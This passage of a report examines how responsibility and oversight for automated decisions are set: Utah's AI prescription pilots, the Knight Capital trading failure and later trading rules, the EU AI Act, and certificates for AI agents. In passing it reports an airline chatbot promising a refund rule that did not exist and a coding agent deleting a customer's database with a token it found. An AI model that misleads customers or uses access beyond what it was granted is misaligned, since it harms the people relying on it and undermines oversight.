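The Act places duties on providers as well as deployers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes providers as the developers of AI systems. A company that has an agent built and runs it under its own name can be both. Article 50 requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI system by the time the conversation starts, unless this is obvious. Although this duty falls on the provider, a shop that buys a finished agent should still check that it identifies itself. Deployers have separate duties under Article 50, for example if they publish deepfakes or use systems that recognise emotions.

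Article 26 goes much further but applies only to high-risk systems. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and report serious incidents. They must also keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months.

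The EU postponed these high-risk duties in 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending regulation took effect on 27 July. Leaseurope, the association of European leasing companies, lists the new dates for stand-alone systems and for systems built into products. In May, before the EU had adopted the final text, Tech Jacks Solutions still gave the original date for the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

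| Duty | Applies from | Ordinary refund or order agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | yes |
| Oversight, monitoring and logs for stand-alone high-risk systems (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 | no |
| The same duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 | no |

According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone high-risk category includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Refunds and restaurant orders aren't on that list. A shop could enter the category if, for example, it also let its agent decide which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. A restaurant could fall under employment if it used AI to evaluate how friendly its employees are, which Burger King is testing in the United States.

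Deployers outside the high-risk category might still want to keep logs, and six months may be too short. The tribunal decided Moffatt's case 15 months after the conversation. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but a company that deletes its traces after six months may have no record of its own to check a customer's account against. It should keep the trace of any disputed decision until the dispute is over.

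### Prescriptions by AI in Utah

Utah decides who is responsible before an agent starts work. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign agreements that relax particular state rules for one company and one product, initially for up to a year. In return, the company accepts safeguards and reports its results. Several of these agreements cover pilots in which AI takes part in prescribing.

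Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that it covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control. The system does not renew controlled substances. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle, and the system checks the photo against a prescription database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the treatment still works. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician.

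Human review decreases over three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, physicians review renewals soon after the system issues them, and in the third they check a random sample. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the AI was prescribing with "no doctor required", which describes the pilot's aim better than its first phase.

Nolla Health's system, which Utah approved in October 2026, can start a new treatment, but only for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month and describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the system makes them for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample. The system may choose only from a short list of topical treatments.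 It must stop or call a physician if the patient is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives somewhat different stages for pilots that start treatments. At first, two independent physicians approve every prescription. To move to the next stage, the company must show, over hundreds of cases, at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI and no missed "hard stops" (cases where the system must not continue). In the last stage, monthly audits cover at least 10% of prescriptions.

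The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the version that the parties signed in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. It makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service. Patients keep every legal claim they would otherwise have. If somebody sues the state offices over the pilot, Doctronic has to cover the cost. Either Doctronic or the office can end the agreement at any time.

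Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), refers to people who are "physically harmed" in its clause on legal remedies, while Doctronic's refers to anyone harmed. A Nolla patient who had lost only money might have to argue over whether the clause covers them, although another clause keeps in force all laws that the agreement doesn't expressly waive.

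Utah also requires companies in the pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI, or to set aside their own money for claims, and forbids broad disclaimers of liability for medical harm. Doctronic says it has such insurance. A right to sue a young company is worth little if the company can't pay, so insurance may matter more to an injured patient than the wording about remedies. The insurance requirement doesn't settle how a court would judge the AI's mistake. Only clinicians and the companies behind the AI systems can pay damages, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* advises clinicians to consider their own exposure, in view of "shared accountability between AI systems and human clinicians".

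### What a clean record proves

If physicians check the first 100 Nolla patients and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With an error rate of p, the chance of 100 correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)^100, which is 37% when p is 1% and just under 5% when p is 3%. For n cases without a mistake, the upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 divided by n.

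| Cases checked without an error | Highest error rate still possible | Wrong decisions per 10,000 patients at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | about 120 |
| 500 | 0.6% | about 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

These limits assume that later patients resemble the first ones, that the company doesn't change the system, and that the physicians notice every mistake. If the company switches to a new model after the 100th patient, only the next 400 cases count towards the limit at the 500th, which becomes 0.75%. If the physicians notice only half the mistakes, the limits double to about 6% after 100 cases and 1.2% after 500.

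The same arithmetic supports a change that Utah made to Doctronic's agreement. Originally, the pilot could move to its second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Spread evenly over ten groups of medicines, that would have been 25 per group, and 25 prescriptions without an error are still consistent with an error rate of up to 11%. Each group now needs 250 of its own, which lowers that limit to 1.2% if none contains an error. Utah has also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

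Agreement with physicians is a weak test when most applicants should be approved. If 96 of 100 applicants should receive their medicine, a system that approved everybody would agree with a perfect physician 96% of the time, above Utah's threshold of 95%, so the separate rule about hard stops is important. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes a more useful comparison. It reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other, but it doesn't give the rates. Reviewers should also record their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation, as was done in a trial of an on-call agent.

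Small samples can't rule out rare but serious harm. If one prescription in 10,000 caused serious harm, a sample of 500 patients would have only about a 5% chance of including such a case. Nolla's pilot limits this risk through its choice of treatments, because a wrong acne cream usually does less damage than a wrong heart medicine. Drugs with dangerous side effects need a much larger trial.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public page on the pilot, states that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its system and the clinicians as no more than a minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, although the office thought the safeguards protected typical users well. The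 office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. A physician was still authorising every request at that point, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing physicians, asked for Doctronic's pilot to be suspended immediately. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. It also argued that renewals are not routine, because each one requires a clinician to look for side effects and new drug interactions and to judge whether the dose is still right. Without these checks, the board said, patients could stay on an unsuitable treatment for months or years.

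The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that the system had to ask about the things the board had listed. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and suggested many changes. The officials didn't dispute that the board had learned of the launch late, and promised to involve it more. The board has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with the AI office.

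The reply is convincing about the first phase but much less so about the later ones, in which patients receive medicine before any physician has looked at the case. The board describes a careful reassessment at each renewal, but Doctronic writes in its proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, a system that asks every patient the same questions could be an improvement on current practice even if it is worse than a careful physician. Running out of medicine while waiting for a renewal also harms patients, which is the company's main argument for the pilot. Utah could compare Doctronic's patients with similar patients who renew in the usual way, counting both missed doses and wrong renewals.

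In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) accepts that refills may seem a modest step but calls Utah's approach a flawed regulatory playbook and urges caution. More pilots are likely, since the state asks the board in its slides to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

### The physician whose name is on the prescription

Every prescription in the pilots carries the name of a licensed physician, which the AI office says ensures that an accountable practitioner is responsible for each one. That is reasonable in the first phase, when the physician reads each case and can refuse the prescription. It is much less so in the last phase, when physicians check only some prescriptions, after they have gone out. If a company issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and its physicians check 100, no physician has read the other 900, and the checks come too late to stop even the 100.

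The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and the human supervisor of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The Amazon engineer with the misconfigured role was in a similar position, although that engineer did make a mistake.

Under Doctronic's agreement, the state's licensing division won't take action against a physician whose only part in a renewal was to be its named prescriber and who had no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the AI office's general assurance that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". The agreement also doesn't stop a patient from suing the physician, and a court would then have to decide how much responsibility a named prescriber has.

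A fairer division of responsibility would depend on what each person could have done. A physician who approved a case would answer for that approval, and a physician who helped write the system's rules would answer for their quality. The company would answer for everything no physician saw. For this to work, reviewers need enough time for each case and the authority to stop the system. A company that requires a physician to approve 60 renewals an hour, or one a minute, should share responsibility for what the physician misses.

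Utah's AI office requires companies to treat a handover to a physician as the system working correctly, and writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by handing over fewer cases. By contrast, a drive-through chain that advertises the share of orders completed without staff has an incentive to hand over fewer orders.

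## Rules for automated decisions in share trading after Knight Capital

Utah negotiates its rules for prescribing agents with one company at a time. In share trading, where software has made decisions without a person for much longer, every firm that connects such software to a stock exchange has to follow the same rules. Most trading programs aren't AI agents, because programmers fix their steps in advance. But like an agent, a trading program can run without an error message while doing something its owner never wanted, and can repeat the mistake thousands of times before anybody reacts.

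### Forty-five minutes on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a US broker that bought and sold shares for customers and for itself, and it accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm's software lost more than $460 million in one morning.

The fault was in Knight's order router, the program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The router had once used a function called Power Peg. If a customer wanted 500 shares, Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that 500 shares had been bought. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which would then have kept buying past 500 shares if it had run.

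In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had switched Power Peg on. From 27 July they installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and Knight didn't require a second person to check the work. The staged installation resembled a canary release but didn't reveal the mistake, presumably because no orders with the flag arrived until the programme began.

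At about 8:01 on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system began emailing a group of employees about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the opening. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market for customer orders that had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were filled but didn't pass this on to the router. From 212 small customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up over half of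 all trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have.

Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raise alerts or block orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account holding the unwanted shares also held trades from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the shares had come from.

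Engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse because incoming orders carried the reused flag, which then switched on Power Peg on those seven servers too.

Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, if the engineers had disconnected the router after five minutes, without knowing the cause, they would have avoided roughly $410 million of the loss. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

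### The rule Knight already had to follow

The SEC adopted the US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, before Knight's failure. Knight had to comply with the first parts from July 2011 and the rest from the end of November 2011. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers use their connection.

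These brokers must check orders automatically before they reach the exchange. They must block any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, as well as duplicates and orders with an abnormal price or size. They must also describe their controls in writing and review them at least once a year. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

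A limit on the size of each order would have done little at Knight, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. The firm needed a limit on its total position. It had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but the router could keep sending orders after the account exceeded it. If Knight's final positions of $6.65 billion had built up evenly, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. Comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it would also have exposed the fault.

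Knight believed that it complied with the rule. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. The chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that the rule requires a different statement. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data from a weekend exercise in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system without asking whether others could also send wrong orders. The operator of an AI agent could easily repeat this mistake by testing every existing safeguard but never looking for failures that none of them covers.

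Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the risk of a similar loss gave other firms a much stronger reason to improve their controls than the risk of a fine.

### What the EU requires

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), adopted in July 2016, after the Knight Capital failure, is more specific than the US rule about how a firm must run its trading software.

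| What went wrong at Knight | US rule, in force in 2012 | EU regulation, adopted in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| The router repeated completed orders | block duplicate orders | disable the system after a set number of repeats |
| Positions grew far beyond the firm's limits | block orders that exceed capital limits | block orders that threaten the firm's risk limits |
| One server missed an update | general duty to manage risks | review material changes beforehand and record who made and approved them |
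| Nobody acted on 97 emails | general duty to manage risks | raise alerts within five seconds and respond in time |
| Trading continued while engineers looked for the fault | general duty to manage risks | be able to cancel all open orders at once, with yearly tests of the shutdown plan |

The regulation requires "kill functionality", an off-switch that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. Like an off-switch for an AI agent, kill functionality stops further damage but doesn't undo what has already been done, so Knight's completed trades would have stood. The automatic limit on repeats is therefore the more important safeguard against a fault like Knight's, because it takes effect without anyone having to notice the problem. Once the limit has switched the system off, only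 a designated member of staff can switch it back on.

Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team have to monitor trading as it happens. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $850,000 during a five-second delay before an alert, and about $31 million more if somebody then took three minutes to respond. Alerts are useful for problems that develop slowly or that the automatic blocks miss, but they couldn't have replaced the blocks.

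Each year, the firm's risk managers must assess its algorithms, controls and emergency plans and write a report. Internal auditors check the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies. The assessment includes a stress test with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

The regulation also requires firms to have enough staff who understand the trading systems, how to test and monitor them, the trading strategies and the firm's legal duties. Firms must keep these skills up to date through training and evaluate them regularly. Risk and compliance staff need the authority to challenge the people who run the algorithms. Each firm specifies the skills itself, since the regulation doesn't set an exam.

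### An exam for algorithm developers

Since 30 January 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms, has required people at these firms who are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing a share-trading algorithm to pass the Series 57 exam and register as securities traders (*Regulatory Notice 16-21*, 2016). The same requirement applies to those who supervise this work from day to day. The certificates now sold for AI work, by contrast, are voluntary.

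A head trader who designs a strategy and a lead developer who directs the team that programs it must both register, but a junior developer on the team normally doesn't have to. A change counts as significant if it affects the algorithm's logic. Choosing a different index for the strategy to follow would usually qualify, while switching to another data supplier would not. A firm that buys a finished algorithm and leaves it unchanged still needs a registered person to monitor its performance.

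FINRA wants each firm to have at least one person who understands both the strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the algorithm will comply with the rules. Registration doesn't guarantee that understanding. The notice describes the aim of registration as "a basic level of familiarity with the regulatory obligations", so someone could pass without being able to build a safe order router.

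The requirement probably wouldn't have applied to the technician who missed Knight's eighth server either. FINRA generally exempts staff who only help put an algorithm into production, because they don't alter the algorithm. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the failure.

With an AI agent, it would be harder to tell who has changed the algorithm. FINRA defines a significant modification as a change to the code, which would exclude an edited prompt or a supplier's update to the model. A similar rule for agents would therefore have to cover changes to prompts, and would depend heavily on the person who monitors the agent.

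### Have the rules reduced failures?

Failures as large as Knight's are rare, so several years without one would prove little, and firms have no reason to publicise errors that their controls stopped. Better evidence exists on whether firms comply. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, refers to a 2022 review of the checks that firms make before sending orders. The review found that practices often differed between firms and were not always robust, six years after the Commission adopted its regulation. In the United States, FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) still has a chapter on the market access rule.

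The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, now expects firms to collect statistics on how often these checks are triggered. These statistics will need careful interpretation, because many of the stopped orders may be legitimate. If a check stops 1,000 orders in a year and staff release 990 of them as legitimate, it has prevented at most ten errors. To find out whether the rules work, regulators would need to know how many mistaken orders per million sent still reach an exchange, and how that rate has changed.

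One objection is that the rules produce paperwork. Knight's staff had to spend considerable time correcting the written description of its controls before they could evaluate any of them. The SEC, however, concluded that the poor description had made the reviews worse. Both can be true, since a firm needs an accurate list of its controls but can mistake the list for an assessment.

The law firm CMS has more specific complaints about ESMA's 2026 guidance. If one company's algorithm generates an order and another company executes it, ESMA seems to hold the executing company responsible. CMS finds it unclear how this would work in practice, because that company may know nothing about how the algorithm reached its decision. ESMA also wants algorithms to be explainable, which many AI tools may not be.

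### Share orders and promises to customers

The automatic checks work because every share order has a price and a quantity, and the market supplies a current price for comparison. The refund shop's check against the price paid works the same way.

The shop can also copy the limits on totals and repeats. If it approves 80% of its 417 hourly requests and pays an average of £30, it refunds about £10,000 an hour. It could set the refund tool to switch off when refunds reach £20,000 in any hour. This would stop an agent that had started paying everyone several times over. It would not detect an increase in wrong decisions from 1% to 2%, which would add at most about £125 an hour.

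The trading rules have the same gap. An order of normal size at the market price passes the checks even if it is a terrible investment. The checks are meant to protect the market and the firm's solvency, so the firm has to judge the quality of its trading decisions separately, just as the shop has to check a sample of its refunds.

A promise to a customer is much harder to check. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. A numerical limit would not have caught this, because no amount or quantity in the answer was too high. The shop could require its agent to record every promise through a tool with fields for the item, the amount and the deadline. The scaffold could compare these with the shop's policy and insert approved wording into the reply. But the agent might still make a promise elsewhere in the message, so the shop would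 also need a grader and human checks.

EU firms must also test that a trading algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". An algorithm with fixed instructions needs only one test of each situation, although Knight shows that firms don't always test the right situations. An agent needs repeated tests of each situation because it may respond differently each time. Limits outside the model carry over to agents better than this testing requirement, because they work the same way however the model reaches its decision.

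### What financial regulators advise on AI agents

Regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to agents. *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's December 2025 report, points out that FINRA's rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. An agent that sends share orders by itself would meet the definition of an algorithmic trading strategy in FINRA's 2016 notice, so the people responsible for it would have to pass the exam. They wouldn't have to if the agent only suggested trades to a person.

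The chapter warns that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them, that their many steps can be hard to audit, and that general-purpose agents may not know enough about finance. It says firms "may wish to consider" how to monitor an agent's access, how to record and restrict its actions, and where to involve a person. For generative AI generally, it suggests keeping prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used, which would help a firm investigate a decline like Claude's in 2025.

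In a January 2026 post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA's Greg Ruppert listed the kinds of agents that brokers had begun to explore, including agents for customer service, software development, fraud detection and market surveillance. He also listed "trade execution agents", which analyse the market, develop strategies and carry out trades with varying degrees of human oversight. The post creates no new requirements and doesn't give the number of firms that use each kind.

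ESMA (2026) published its guidance for national regulators on 26 February. It isn't binding, but it shows what EU regulators will look for. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, another law firm's summary, says an algorithm falls under the EU's rules if it determines any part of an order, such as its timing or price, even if a person approves the order before it is sent. An AI agent that drafts orders for a trader could therefore come under those rules but not FINRA's registration requirement.

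ESMA expects firms to cover AI in their yearly self-assessment and to ensure that compliance staff understand how it affects an algorithm's decisions. When setting order limits, firms should consider whether the signals behind the orders come from technology that can give different results for the same input, and should account for the risks of generative AI. Firms must retest an algorithm after any modification that may alter its behaviour. This is broader than FINRA's definition and seems to include an edited prompt or a new model.

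ESMA holds a firm fully responsible even if it bought the algorithm from a supplier. According to CMS, the firm must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. Trading isn't a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, so the Act's duties on oversight and logs don't apply to it. However, ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

FINRA's newest advice is more concrete. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) covers the report FINRA published on 7 December. A quarter of member firms told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. The practices FINRA suggests for agents include narrow access to systems, detailed logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and changes to customers' accounts. A broker that followed this advice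 could let an agent investigate a complaint about a fee and recommend a refund, but a person or a conventional program would have to make the payment.

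## Standards, training and certificates for people who run AI agents

In the United States, people who design share-trading algorithms must pass an exam, but no comparable rule covers people who run AI agents that handle refunds. Some in the industry think the work lacks standards altogether. The headline of a TechRadar opinion piece, *AI agents in live operations require new standards and management*, suggests this view, but the article itself recommends familiar precautions, such as deciding beforehand what an agent may do, naming the person accountable, and building in approvals and an off-switch. Its author, Oana Beattie of the IT services company Kyndryl, also argues that no organisation can manage all this alone. Kyndryl sells such help, so it has a commercial interest in that claim.

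Existing standards cover organisations, products and data formats much better than they cover the people who run agents. The table sorts the main certificates by what they certify. Its exam details come from *The Agentic AI Certification Landscape*, a mid-2026 newsletter comparison by rickhigh.

| Certificate | Certifies | Requirements | Checks on live operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | an organisation | policies, responsibilities and processes for managing AI | looks at processes, not at an agent's behaviour |
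| AIUC-1 | an agent product | more than 50 controls, a yearly audit, quarterly technical tests | tests the agent and reviews its logs |
| NVIDIA Agentic AI Professional | a person | 60 to 70 questions in 120 minutes, $200 | questions about monitoring |
| Google Professional Machine Learning Engineer | a person | 60 questions in 120 minutes, $200 | questions about monitoring |
| Claude Certified Architect (Anthropic) | a person | 60 questions in 120 minutes, $99 | a few questions about monitoring |
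| AWS Generative AI Developer – Professional | a person | multiple-choice questions and case studies, $300 | a few questions about monitoring |

These standards, training programs and certificates are all voluntary. *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, an audit firm that sells such assessments, mentions customers who ask suppliers for evidence of AI governance, but names no law or major buyer that requires a particular certificate.

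### Certificates for organisations and products

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and accredited certification bodies check whether the organisation meets it. Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard targets the management system, not the agent. A shop with an excellent procedure for investigating wrong refunds could therefore earn the certificate even if its agent makes many of them.

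The AIUC-1 standard covers AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures agents, launched it in 2025. According to Schellman, AIUC first looks for gaps in a company's policies and safeguards and helps to close them. It then tests the agent for problems such as invented facts, leaked data, unsafe tool calls and prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Finally, an audit firm reviews the evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

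The audit covers much of what an operator needs day to day, such as a plan for failures and human review of harmful outputs. Sensiba, another audit firm, writes that auditors must examine the agent's production code, configuration and logs. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers an audit of the company's policies, processes and operational controls under the same scheme. Fin, a certified maker of customer-service agents, recommends the standard in *AIUC-1 Certification* to companies whose agents use customer data, call tools or escalate cases. A company that buys a refund agent can therefore already ask for a certificate written for such agents.

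The scheme gained support in the second half of 2026. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its own agents had earned the certificate after more than 900 technical tests. In October the AICPA, the US accountants' institute, formed a partnership with AIUC on what the two call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established report on a service company's general controls (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). The AICPA has also proposed revised criteria for SOC 2 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). BlackLine, which makes accounting software, earned an AIUC-1 certificate in November and describes itself as the first "agentic financial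 operations platform" to do so (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

### What an AIUC-1 certificate can show

KPMG doesn't report how many of the 900 tests its agent passed. Even if the agent passed them all, its failure rate on such tests could still be as high as 0.33%. If the tests covered nine kinds of risk with 100 tests each, the failure rate for any one kind could be as high as 3%. Most of the tests are attempts to trick the agent, but most of the refund shop's customers only want their money back. The shop's agent could resist every attack and still wrongly refund a whole set when only one part is broken, so the shop would have to measure that error rate itself.

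Quarterly tests can also miss faults that come and go. The Claude Code bug that deleted the agent's earlier reasoning lasted 15 days in March and April 2026. Testing on one day in every 90 would have had about a one in six chance of falling within that period, and could have caught the bug only if the test included an hour's pause.

A buyer also has to check what the certificate covers. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to submit, and with which tools and data. Much of the risk may also lie with the customer. KPMG's announcement lists Cursor among the certified companies, without a date. Cursor's agent deleted the PocketOS database in April. A test of the product might have revealed that the agent would use any token it found, but not that PocketOS had left a powerful one in a file.

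AIUC's business model raises doubts about its independence. It writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. By Schellman's account, it also helps companies prepare for the tests. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified bad agents. This gives AIUC a reason to certify carefully, but only for agents it also insures, and only for the part of the loss it bears itself.

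Auditors are a partial safeguard. Schellman says it has no conflict of interest because it doesn't advise the companies it assesses, but vendors choose their auditor and may not rehire a strict one. Buyers can partly address this by asking for the latest quarterly results along with the certificate, as Zeltser suggests.

### Exams for individuals

NVIDIA's exam comes closest to testing an operator's work. One of its five subject areas covers evaluation, live monitoring and troubleshooting. However, the questions are multiple choice, and candidates have about two minutes for each. A candidate could know that operators should monitor for drift but be unable to find it in 10,000 refund decisions.

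The suppliers that set these exams also sell the products they cover. One subject area of NVIDIA's exam covers the company's own platform, which is of little use to a business that rents its model from Anthropic. Anthropic's exam gives the most weight, 27%, to designing agents and coordinating their work. AWS's beginner exam hardly covers monitoring. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, offers AI credentials that don't depend on one supplier, but they are for people who audit or secure AI systems.

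LangChain's free courses include exercises with its monitoring software. Rickhigh estimates that the courses are 80% hands-on, compared with 40% for NVIDIA's certificate, but warns that the vendors don't publish such figures. LangChain awards its certificate for completing the course, without a supervised exam. Neither certificate shows an employer how an applicant would handle a live agent that has started to go wrong, because NVIDIA's is based on answering questions and LangChain's on completing exercises.

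### Guidance that certifies nobody

The US standards institute, NIST, publishes an AI risk management framework that many companies use as guidance, but nobody can earn a certificate directly from it. In 2025 NIST also released a draft profile on cybersecurity and AI. In 2026 Singapore published a framework specifically for agentic AI, which is also guidance.

AWS's *Operational practices for agentic AI systems* is closer to an operator's daily work. It describes five levels that a company can use to assess its own maturity.

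| Level | What a company at this level does |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | relies on what individual developers know, and usually discovers failures in production |
| 2. Emerging | writes a job description for each agent, with measurable goals, and basic instructions for handing cases to people |
| 3. Defined | uses the same documents and failure tests in every team, and blocks releases that fail |
| 4. Proactive | evaluates agents regularly, with alarms that start automatic repairs |
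| 5. Optimized | turns each production incident into a new test automatically |

An organization could use the second and third levels as a checklist. The job description is particularly useful because AWS finds that teams often define an agent by what it can do rather than what it is accountable for, so operators can't tell whether it is working. AWS also warns that teams write such documents once and never revisit them. Amazon had this problem when an AI tool drew bad advice from an outdated internal wiki.

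The upper levels need more caution, because their recommended tools include several AWS products and automatic repair counts as progress. An agent that repairs its own mistakes can make them worse, as Lorin Hochstein fears, so a company that stays at level 3 and has an engineer approve repairs may be safer than one at level 4.

Other standards concern the records that agents leave. OpenTelemetry's unfinished format covers what goes into a trace. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation introduced TRACE, an open standard for evidence from running agents. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) describes this evidence as "hardware-attested", meaning that the computer's hardware authenticates it. Such evidence could help a company convince a court that nobody had altered its records, but not that the agent's decision was right.

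### How developers oversee their agents

The most detailed account of the work of overseeing agents comes from software development. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, which also employed the researchers. Nearly all 17 used agents several times a week.

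The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and went over a plan with it. They split large jobs into small ones so that the agent had fewer decisions to make and they had less to check at a time. Some developers spent a lot of time on this, while others kept the default settings. One used an agent that another team had set up and had no say in which model it ran on.

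Hardly any of the people Dhanorkar and colleagues studied watched the agent while it worked. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Correcting an agent midway often failed, and one developer had to stop, rewrite the prompt and start again. Anthropic similarly found that even experienced users of Claude Code rarely interrupted it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that small tasks made watching seem unnecessary, so people who give agents longer tasks may need to watch more.

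Developers did most of their checking afterwards. One approved every line that went into a larger system, because colleagues relied on knowing exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Between these extremes, developers used four shortcuts, each with an equivalent for a refund agent.

| Developers' shortcut | Equivalent for a refund agent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
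| judge the work by the agent's plan | read the agent's reason for a refund, but not the payment record | the agent gives a good reason and pays the wrong amount |
| accept code that passes its tests | accept any refund no larger than the price paid | the kettle was never broken |
| skim the result and the agent's summary | skim the conversation | £340 looks much like £34 |
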